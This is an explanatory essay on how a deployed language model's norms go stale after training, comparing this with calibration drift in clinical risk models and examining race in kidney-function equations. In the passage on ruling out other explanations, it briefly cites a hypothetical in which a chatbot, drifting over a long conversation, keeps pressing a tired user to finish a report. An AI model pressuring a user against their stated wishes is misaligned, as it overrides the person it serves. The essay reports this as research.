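# How a deployed AI model's norms become outdated, and how to detect and correct this

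## How training fixes a model's norms while the world changes

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers adjust during training. Along with grammar and facts, training gives the model norms, which are standards for what to recommend, what to permit, what to treat as offensive, and whose wishes to put first when two people want different things. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights after release, so the deployed model, the one people use, keeps the same weights until somebody updates or replaces it. Anthropic gives each release of its Claude models its own identifier, never changes the weights behind that identifier, and ships any update under a new one.

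Meanwhile, medical bodies withdraw old advice, courts overturn rules, and people start to call themselves by a word that was an insult a generation ago. A norm that was sound when training ended can then become outdated, meaning that the standard it once met has changed. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or anything in the model breaking, and the model keeps producing the same fluent answer as before.

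### Where the norms come from

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which developers have it predict the next word across a very large collection of existing text. Nobody writes norms into this stage, but the text contains many, because people who write about families, doctors or crime show in passing what they regard as normal. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model which faithfully reproduces the patterns of this language necessarily reproduces those assumptions. Their example is a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) describes the pretrained model as a mixture of personas with no core set of values, which developers try to steer with later training.

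The steering usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In preference training, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train the model to give the kind of answer people chose, commonly with a penalty for departing too far from its starting behaviour.

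Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that fine-tuning did more than preference training on human comparisons to set a model's stance, and did so early. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to models from two open families at many points during training, and had another model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, instead moved its answers 0.15 towards support. Preference training on a standard dataset mostly changed answers less, though one method still moved those on climate change 0.27 towards support. The researchers'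 explanation for the smaller changes is that the better and worse answers in such datasets tend to express the same values, so comparing them provides little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could shift the model's stance.

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model that tends to reply neutrally. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned this tendency from those answers. If so, training data can pass norms from an old model to a new one, even when the new model is otherwise up to date.

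How much pretraining contributes is less settled, because Bhatia and colleagues did not study it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological account of polite speech to measure how models weigh competing aims. It found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more lasting effect than the choice of feedback data or training method. The two studies measure different things and do not contradict each other, and both give some reason to doubt that another round of ordinary human feedback would by itself bring a model's norms up to date.

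Some developers also write a document describing how a model should behave, then train the model to follow it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. The document ranks instructions by authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever a user asks, while users and application developers can change defaults such as tone. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses Claude to turn it into training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. A written rule changes a model's weights only through training, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training may lag behind revisions of the document. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

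The remaining source is whatever text accompanies a request. A company that runs a chatbot usually places a standing set of instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation. One correction made this way appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which directs people who need support with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline because the helpline of another organisation, NEDA, has closed permanently. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, copied a similar passage from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. It describes a suspension of two other Claude models that happened after the training data ended, so the model would otherwise have no record of it.

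### What release freezes

Pretraining text, example answers and human preferences all shape the model's weights, so their influence is fixed at release. Whoever runs the chatbot can still rewrite the system prompt, or give the model a newer document, within hours. Written behaviour rules can influence the model through both its weights and its system prompt. A developer can amend a rule in a day and paste the new version into the system prompt, but a model trained on last year's rules keeps what it learned until someone trains it again.

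The quick route works only for changes that the company notices. Somebody at Anthropic had to learn that the helpline had closed and write a sentence about it. A closed helpline is easy to notice, but attitudes to a word or a way of life shift without any announcement, so a company may miss the change.

The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the model's training data. Companies publish it, sometimes with a second, earlier date. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as trained on public information through July 2025, but gives January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Even a new model is therefore some months behind, and the gap grows while it is in use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, that model was released on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June, and the company will not retire it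 before September 2027. By then its newest training text will be more than a year old. Older models can be much further behind. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave dates from August 2023 to January 2026.

The cutoff date probably makes a model seem more current than it is, because it marks the newest training text and much of the text is older. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, describe the same effect in medicine. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection, a model fitted to all five years will match the middle of the period rather than the end. Similarly, a language model's norms may reflect attitudes from well before its cutoff, unless fine-tuning happens to correct this.

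### Changes in cases, answers and words

Time can open a gap between a model and its surroundings in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

The questions people ask a model can change after it is trained. For example, people who use a model for advice on manners might at first ask mostly about wedding invitations, and a few years later mostly about video calls. Even if the rules of politeness stayed the same, most of the questions would now be about a topic that the model's training covered poorly.

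The right answer to a question can change over time. In May 2023, American colleges could take an applicant's race into account, within limits. By the end of June they could not, because the Supreme Court had ruled against the practice. In *A Moral Imperative*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, whose training data ended in early 2023, on this subject. When pressed to pick a side, the model favoured counting race as one factor among many. When the researchers supplied the ruling and asked again, it favoured race-neutral policies. The test covered only one model and a handful of prompts, and outdated training data doesn't explain all of the error, since the model also cited a 2020 Supreme Court case that never took place. The researchers also used the law as a stand-in for people's values, which is convenient but open to dispute, because people may still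 think a practice is right after a court forbids it.

A word's meaning can change while the norm behind its use stays the same. "Queer" was widely a slur before LGBT+ people reclaimed it as a name for themselves. A forum moderator who still deletes every post containing it is applying a current norm, against insulting people, to a word that often no longer insults anyone. Weidinger and colleagues add that only members of the group may use some reclaimed words without offence, so the moderator would need to know both how the word is used now and who is using it.

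Before chatbots were common, language technology researchers studied such effects under the name temporal misalignment, which means a mismatch between the period a model's training data comes from and the period in which people test or use the model. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) ran more than 500 experiments on eight tasks, mainly with GPT-2, an early language model that is tiny by present standards. They scored most tasks on F1, which has a maximum of 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The losses varied widely between tasks. Scores for predicting a Yelp review's star rating from its text fell by about one point over five years, while scores for guessing whether a politician's tweet came from a Republican or a Democrat fell by as much as 40.

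On the political task, a model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. The age of the training data explains only part of this drop, because the 2020 tweets were also harder to classify. A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on them. The mix of tweets had changed too. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the proportions had reversed. Luu and colleagues distinguished in principle between a shift in the task, where the same text should get a different label, and a shift in the language itself, but they did not try to separate the two because they judged it too difficult.

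Luu and colleagues also tried to update the 2015 model by giving it extra pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020. Its score on the 2020 test rose only from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 produced a score of 78.0. Newer text was therefore a poor substitute for newer labels. These figures may not hold for current models, and guessing a politician's party is not a test of norms. Luu and colleagues suggested that labels recording social norms may go stale in the same way, but they did not test this.

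### Where the concern came from

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, gave an early and clear warning that a model's norms can become outdated, a problem they called value lock-in. They argued that a model trained on the language of one moment may enshrine temporary values, and they borrowed the phrase "frozen moments" for the result. Such a model falls behind and, more troublingly, may hold other people back. If a system always picks the most probable next word, the most common view can become the only one it expresses. People who use the system may adopt its wording, and their writing then enters the training data of later models, which makes it harder for a movement to change how people speak. They conclude that developers must keep updating a model with newer and broader data unless they mean it to represent a particular community and time.

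This was a forecast. Weidinger and colleagues cited experiments on predicting text from later periods, in which newer data helped but a larger model alone did not. They had no comparable measurements for norms. The forecast now looks too pessimistic in one respect, because developers replace their models often. By November 2026, all four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* had cutoffs of June 2026, so the latest models don't stay tied to one period for long. A slower version of the problem remains plausible, in which each new model learns again from old text and partly from what earlier models wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports some loss of diversity in people's conversations with chatbots around the release of new versions, and treats this as partial support for such a feedback loop.

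Doctors encountered the general problem earlier with risk models, which use a patient's characteristics to estimate the chance of some outcome, such as death after an operation. Jenkins and colleagues describe how these models become less accurate as patients, the prevalence of disease and health policies change, which clinicians call calibration drift. EuroSCORE, a European model for heart surgery from 1999, went out of date quickly because surgical results improved, but its replacement did not arrive until 2012. The makers of QRISK, a British model for heart disease and stroke, now update it every year.

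This experience makes medicine a good place to look for methods. Hospitals can check a risk model's prediction against an outcome, such as whether a patient survived an operation. Registries and health records preserve these outcomes for many years, so hospitals can see when the predictions began to go wrong. Regulators also already have a say in how a manufacturer may change a medical device. But no comparable outcome can prove that a norm, such as a definition of "family", is outdated, so a method that works for predicted risks may fail for norms.

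How do clinicians notice that a model is outdated, and which of their methods also work for language models? When does a norm count as outdated, and by whose standard? How outdated are the medical advice and social attitudes that current language models express? A developer also needs to know what to monitor after release, given that a popular model may change the opinions it is measured against. Once the drift is clear, someone has to decide whether to leave the model alone, adjust it or retrain it, and someone may have to approve that decision.

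## Calibration drift in clinical prediction models

Statisticians judge clinical prediction models, which estimate patients' medical risks, mainly on discrimination and calibration. A model discriminates well if it gives higher predictions to patients who go on to have the outcome than to patients who don't. It is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. As a model ages, it usually keeps ranking patients well, but its probabilities become wrong.

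### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 surgical patients a year into three risk groups. In the first year the predictions are exactly right. Over the next ten years safer surgery halves the death rate in every group, but nobody updates the model.

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk of death | Deaths in first year | Deaths ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
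| Low risk | 500 | 2% | 10 | 5 |
| Middle risk | 300 | 10% | 30 | 15 |
| High risk | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 40 |

Every prediction is now twice as high as it should be, but the model still ranks patients almost as well as before. The usual measure of ranking is the c-statistic, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Here the c-statistic falls only from 0.74 to 0.73.

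The simplest check on calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. In this hospital it falls from 80/80 = 1 to 40/80 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates it.

The error matters when someone acts on the predicted risk. If the surgeons declined to operate on anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they would now turn away 200 patients a year whose real risk is 10%. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real British example. In a test on two million patients, two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 (AUC 0.771) and NICE Framingham (AUC 0.776), ranked people about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select almost twice as many men aged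 35 to 74 for treatment as QRISK2 would (206 per 1,000, against 110).

A method known as logistic recalibration gives more detail about the error. Many clinical models multiply each of a patient's characteristics by a weight and add up the results. The total, the linear predictor, is the predicted risk on the logit scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. To check the model on new patients, statisticians fit this equation:

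logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × (the model's linear predictor)

Y = 1 means the patient had the outcome. If the fitted values are a = 0 and b = 1, the equation returns the model's own predictions, which need no correction of this kind.

The intercept, a, corrects the general level of risk. Statisticians usually estimate it with b held at 1, and a negative value then means that the model overestimates risk. For the imaginary hospital, a is about −0.77, which multiplies each patient's predicted odds of death by 0.46. Predictions of 2%, 10% and 20% become 0.9%, 4.9% and 10.3%, close to the new death rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

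The slope, b, corrects the spread. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. Van Calster and colleagues report a slope of 0.63 for a model of coronary artery disease when other researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. If a were 0, that slope would mean a prediction of 90% corresponded to a real risk of 80%, and 10% to a real risk of 20%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too moderate.

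A model with a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still be wrong within some range of risk. Only a curve of observed against predicted risk shows this error. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for such a curve. They regard perfect calibration, in which predicted risks are correct for every possible combination of patient characteristics, as utopian.

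### Kidney injury and death among US veterans

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared how different kinds of model age. They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury acquired in hospital. Some were regression models, which use weights as described above. Others were machine learning models, including a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. The researchers then tested all seven on admissions from each of the next nine years.

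All seven models kept their discrimination, with c-statistics of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overpredicted kidney injury. The random forest and the neural network stayed calibrated over ranges of risk that covered more of the admissions, and their overprediction stayed small and stable, while the regression models' overprediction grew over the years.

In the meantime, the share of admissions with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) note in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Patients also became older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and their use of various medicines rose. The falling rate alone could explain much of the overprediction, since a model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would end with an observed-to-expected ratio of 6.2/7.7, or 0.81. Davis and colleagues found a strong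 link between the falling rate and the overprediction. They also found that the associations between patients' characteristics and kidney injury had changed, and that these changes coincided with the growing differences between types of model.

Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, paired this work with a companion study of death within 30 days of admission. The companion study also compared seven models, and again discrimination held up, calibration worsened, and overprediction grew as the event rate declined. The random forest and the neural network again drifted less than most regressions. But one regression, with an L2 penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during fitting, drifted about as little as the random forest, so smaller drift is not unique to machine learning. In the mortality study, these three methods were all less sensitive to changes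 in the mix of patients, though the L2 penalty had no such reported benefit for kidney injury. Machine learning does not prevent drift either, since *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery*, which covered more than 220,000 patients, found some calibration drift in every model it tested.

Davis built models for research, but Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied one that the veterans' health service was using. This model, the Care Assessment Needs score, estimates the chance that a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days, for more than five million people a year. The mean predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of patients who died or entered hospital within that time fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The observed-to-expected ratio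 therefore fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, while the AUC remained stable. Among patients the score placed in the top tenth for risk, the share who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

Kolla and colleagues found that the drift followed a stable period, with no significant change between the scores of 2016 and 2018. They associate the later decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, when people used hospitals and clinics differently. The pandemic may not be the whole explanation, since the outcome rate had already dropped to 3.1% for the scores of December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up ended in March 2020. The health service began using this version of the score in January 2019, so the stable period came before its release and the drift appeared within its first two years of use.

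### Ten years of heart surgery

EuroSCORE, the European heart surgery model from 1999, has one of the longest records of drift. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers collected data in eight countries between September and December 1995, and the final database covered 13,302 patients. The model's weights therefore reflect the risks of heart surgery in late 1995.

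*Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* tracked the model's performance over 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the mean predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The published ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.37. (The percentages above give 0.73 for the start, a difference that rounding does not fully explain but that is too small to matter here.) By the end, the model predicted nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem.

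The predictions rose because the patients changed. Their mean age increased from 64.6 to 67.2, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and the share having a coronary bypass and no other procedure fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Even so, the death rate fell by about a third, so the ratio of observed to predicted deaths halved. If the model's weights were still roughly right relative to one another, a patient with the same recorded characteristics faced about half the risk in 2011 as in 2001.

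That estimate may make the surgeons look slightly better than they are, because a surgeon who accepts more patients in their eighties can still choose the fitter ones, and EuroSCORE may not record what makes them fitter. But ageing alone can't account for the drift, which also appears within age groups. In *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, a national series covering 2002 to 2016, mean predicted risk for patients aged 70 to 79 rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%, so the ratio of observed to predicted mortality fell from 0.65 to 0.28. For patients aged 80 and over, it fell from 0.63 to 0.29.

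Health services also use such models to judge hospitals, by comparing each hospital's deaths with the number predicted for its patients. With a national ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.37, a hospital could have twice its peers' death rate for similar patients and still appear to do better than expected.

Nashef, Sharples and colleagues (2012) built the replacement, EuroSCORE II, from data on 22,381 patients. The old logistic model predicted a mortality of 7.57% for these patients, but the actual figure was 3.9%. The new model then overpredicted as well. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 in three-month intervals, and the ratio of observed to predicted mortality ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. Researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3.

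### What makes the predictions wrong

Better treatment is the usual explanation for EuroSCORE's decline. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, a study at one Dutch centre, attributes the overestimation to improved care around the time of the operation. Better treatment changes the right answer for the same patient, much as a court ruling can change the right answer to a familiar question. If the better treatment helps all patients in about the same proportion, as in the imaginary hospital, a new value of *a* corrects most of the error.

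*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) calls this level drift. It uses the term structural drift for cases where the predictors' proper weights have changed, so adjusting the intercept is not enough. In its data from Silesian intensive care units between 2010 and 2020, the model's slope stayed near 1 on later patients and its discrimination held. Only the intercept moved, even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a characteristic and death differed significantly between eras, which looks like structural drift. The changes in the separate associations partly cancelled out. A list of changed associations is therefore a poor guide to how badly a whole model has drifted.

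Case mix, the kinds of patients a hospital sees, can change without harming a model's calibration. If patients get older and the model gives age the right weight, predictions rise as they should. Calibration drifts when the change involves something the model leaves out, or when a characteristic no longer indicates what it used to. During the pandemic, for instance, few clinic visits could mean that a patient was well or that the clinic had moved its appointments to the telephone. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 of their model's inputs, many related to visits, admissions and laboratory tests, but retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift.

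Measurement can change while the patients stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians who recorded more use had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians also disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A clinic that trained its staff to ask more carefully would immediately change the model's inputs. More careful measurement can even make predictions worse, because the model was fitted to less careful measurements. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI systems in use, found that missing inputs, late data and similar problems were more strongly associated with lost calibration than population changes were, and often appeared before calibration was lost.

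The definition of the outcome can change too. One reason EuroSCORE's record is so easy to read is that death has a stable definition, which delirium lacks. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which rates of delirium varied widely because researchers diagnosed it with many different scales and interviews, some once a day and others more often. If a hospital starts to check its patients twice as often, it will probably find more delirium, and a previously calibrated model will appear to underpredict. Experts may disagree even when the criteria are fixed. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays, they were unanimous on only 52. Administrative records have similar problems. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* explains that the US veterans' health service recalibrates its hospital mortality model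 every year partly because diagnosis and coding change.

An observed-to-expected ratio of 0.8 doesn't show whether fewer patients fell ill or doctors began to count the illness differently. Someone has to find out which happened and, if the counting changed, decide which way of counting is right. This problem is more common with norms than with deaths, because a norm becomes outdated precisely when the standard for judging it changes. The calibration check only partly applies to language models. If a model estimates what share of people approve of something, a survey can provide the observed frequency. When the model recommends or condemns something, it has not predicted a frequency, so no ratio can be calculated until somebody chooses a standard and a way to score the answer against it.

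### Why no validation is final

Before a hospital adopts a model, researchers normally validate it, which means testing it on patients other than those used to build it. Van Calster and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that a good result never validates a model permanently.

Part of their argument is that patients differ between hospitals, even hospitals of the same type in the same country. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, and every model tested ranked patients by risk more accurately at the specialist centres. A model predicting death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average observed-to-expected ratio of 0.65, and the expected range for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model would predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred,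 and at the high end, just over half as many. A good result at one hospital is little guide to where in that range the next hospital will fall.

Equipment and working habits also differ between hospitals, and a model can come to depend on them. One model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched for age, weight and similar characteristics. When they also matched for scanner type, order priority and other aspects of hospital workflow, it fell to 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

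Populations and measurements keep changing after a model is validated, as they did for Davis's kidney models and for EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated. Using a model can make it outdated sooner, since doctors who act on its warning may prevent the outcome it predicted. A validation study covers only one population at one time, and Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a model "validated" just because its c-statistic passed a threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8.

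They would find good results from dozens of varied places, with recent data, reassuring, and they want more such studies. But they deny that even those results would guarantee good performance in a new hospital or in later years. They partly accept the objection that this standard is impossible to meet, since no amount of testing proves that anything will work in the future.

Not every model deteriorates quickly. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. It found signs of a calibration shift for sepsis and delirium but no clear rise in error over the years, and the models remained as useful for clinical decisions as before. But nobody could have known this from the original validation. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital test a model on its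 own patients before adopting it, then consider monitoring its performance and updating it when calibration becomes a problem.

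## What makes a norm outdated

Nobody can check a norm without first choosing a standard for it to meet, so the definition of an outdated norm has to include one. Let S be a reference standard, meaning whatever someone checks the model's answers against, such as a clinical guideline, an opinion survey or a company's written rules. A model's norm is outdated relative to S if:

1. the norm met S as S stood at the model's training cutoff;
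2. the norm does not meet S as S stands today; and
3. the reason is that S has changed, while the model has not.

S has to be something that can change, such as whichever American guideline on kidney disease is current. If S were the text of the 2009 edition, which is fixed, a norm that once met it would always meet it.

The definition doesn't require the new version of S to be better than the old one. If a government replaces a good law with a bad one, a model that still gives advice under the good law is outdated relative to current law. A norm can also be outdated relative to one standard and current relative to another, and the definition doesn't determine which standard a developer should use.

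### Ruling out other explanations

When a model's answer fails today's version of S, an outdated norm is only one possible cause.

The model itself may have changed, either because its developer trained it further or because a long conversation altered its behavior. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) proposes that a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the conversation and influence its later ones, until the user's latest message has less effect than it should. Yao gives the example of an imagined user who keeps refusing to finish a work report because of tiredness, while the chatbot keeps finding new ways to persuade them, but does not measure how often such drift happens. An auditor can check for both kinds of change by asking the original version of the model the same question several times, since answers vary, and starting a new conversation each time. If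 the original version gives an acceptable answer, the norm it learned in training is not the problem.

If a model's answer also fails the version of S that applied at the training cutoff, the norm behind it may have been wrong from the start. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) reports that chatbots sometimes made up formulas for kidney function and lung capacity. A made-up formula fails both the old and new guidelines, so it did not become outdated.

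Sometimes the norm is sound but the model applies it to outdated facts. A model that still recommends the closed eating-disorder helpline is following the good norm of directing people to support. An auditor can check for this by supplying the current facts and asking again. If the model now answers correctly, the norm was fine. This test works only if the auditor leaves out the new standard, because a model may follow whatever rule it has just read. Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave Gemini the new standard itself when they told it about the Supreme Court's ruling on college admissions, so its changed answer doesn't show that only its facts were outdated.

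Finally, a norm can become unpopular without becoming outdated. Suppose most drivers in a town stop signalling before they turn. A model that advises signalling now disagrees with most of them, but its advice still agrees with the highway code. Whether the norm is outdated depends on whether S has changed, which for the highway code means an official amendment. But if S is a survey of what local drivers approve of, a loss of popularity is a change in S, and the norm is outdated relative to it.

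### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. More creatinine means a lower estimate. In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published an equation that used creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In 2021 the group published a replacement that left race out.

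*Association between Kidney Function and Framingham Global Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score* and *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* give the older and newer formulas. For a man with more than 0.9 mg/dL of creatinine, they are:

2009: GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

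For a man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.69, the 2009 equation gives 18.0 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size, if he is white and 20.9 (18.0 × 1.159) if he is Black. In the United States, one way to start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant is to have an estimate of 20 or less. The white man would therefore qualify by this route and the Black man would not, despite having the same age and blood test result. The 2021 equation gives both men 19.1, so both qualify. The multiplier in the 2009 equation kept a Black patient above the threshold whenever the result without it was between about 17.3 and 20.

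The new equation was not simply more accurate than the one it replaced. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. This table shows the median errors, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
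|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021 | −3.6 | +3.9 |

The 2021 equation's error for Black participants was about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. Its error for everyone else grew, and the gap between the groups widened from 3.2 to 7.6. Inker and colleagues also tested equations that left out race but used both creatinine and cystatin C, another substance in the blood. These were more accurate than the new equations that used creatinine alone, and the differences between the groups were smaller.

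### Did the multiplier become outdated, or was it always wrong?

The case for calling the race multiplier outdated begins with the 2009 equation's purpose, which was to predict measured GFR as closely as possible. Its developers had data on 8,254 people, nearly a third of them Black. As *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* explains, they selected the predictors by regression, and race was one of them. The resulting equation was unbiased for both Black and non-Black people in those data. Later evidence did not show that dropping race made creatinine-based estimates more accurate. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which leaving race out produced larger bias and poorer accuracy. On this view, the multiplier served its purpose, and medicine later added the requirement that an equation should not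 use race.

Critics reply that the multiplier never had a proper justification. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) calls this a misconception with no evidence behind it. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports the broader criticism that race correction lacks a robust scientific basis and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Race is a social category covering people of very varied ancestry, so even a correct group average may be wrong for a particular patient. On this view, these objections applied as much in 2009 as in 2021, so the right answer had stayed the same and doctors were late to recognize it.

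The two sides are using different standards. The multiplier is outdated under current American guidance, but it was wrong from the start under a rule against treating race as biology. If the only standard is accuracy from creatinine alone, it is arguably neither, since the old equation still performs about as well as the new one. Guidance also differs by region. According to *CYSTATIN C* (2024), the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients.

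An American hospital should stop using the multiplier whether it was always wrong or only became outdated. The distinction matters more for past decisions. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets rules for American transplant hospitals, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black patients whom the old estimates had held back, so that they could get credit for the waiting time they had lost. Giving that credit is easier to justify if the multiplier was already wrong when hospitals used it. If it had only become outdated, someone could argue that the earlier waits were fair by the standards of the time.

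The American Kidney Fund reports that the correction shortened waits for more than 21,000 people, by just over a year and a half on average. It also cites a study that associated the policy with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients.

### Do language models repeat the old formula?

In mid-2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, and doctors reviewed the answers. When asked how to calculate estimated GFR, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended the outdated practice of using race, and sometimes defended it with the claim about Black patients' muscle mass. On lung capacity, the models brought in race only when the question mentioned it. These results are historical, since all four models are now several generations old.

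*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) tested Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, on the same nine questions. The model's answers on lung capacity contained no inappropriate racial content, but reviewers still found some of the behaviour that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

A model might describe the right formula when asked about it and still use race when it estimates a patient's kidney function. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, labelled each one Black or white, and had three models estimate every patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the 2009 form to the answers to find the race multiplier each model was in effect applying.

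| Source | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate for a Black patient if a similar white patient gets 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 came very close to the old multiplier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it, so it can't just have been applying the 2009 equation correctly. Both models' estimates were also too high for reasons unrelated to race, averaging 112 and 109, while the 2021 equation gives an average of 93 for the same patients. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about models people use now.

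Han and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, three years after the replacement equation appeared. Relative to American guidance, the model's norm was already wrong when the model was new, so it was not outdated by the definition above. Some of the text the model learned from had become outdated, because doctors had been using race-based equations since 1999. GPT-4 is closer to a true case of an outdated norm, because most of its training data ended in September 2021, around the time of the change.

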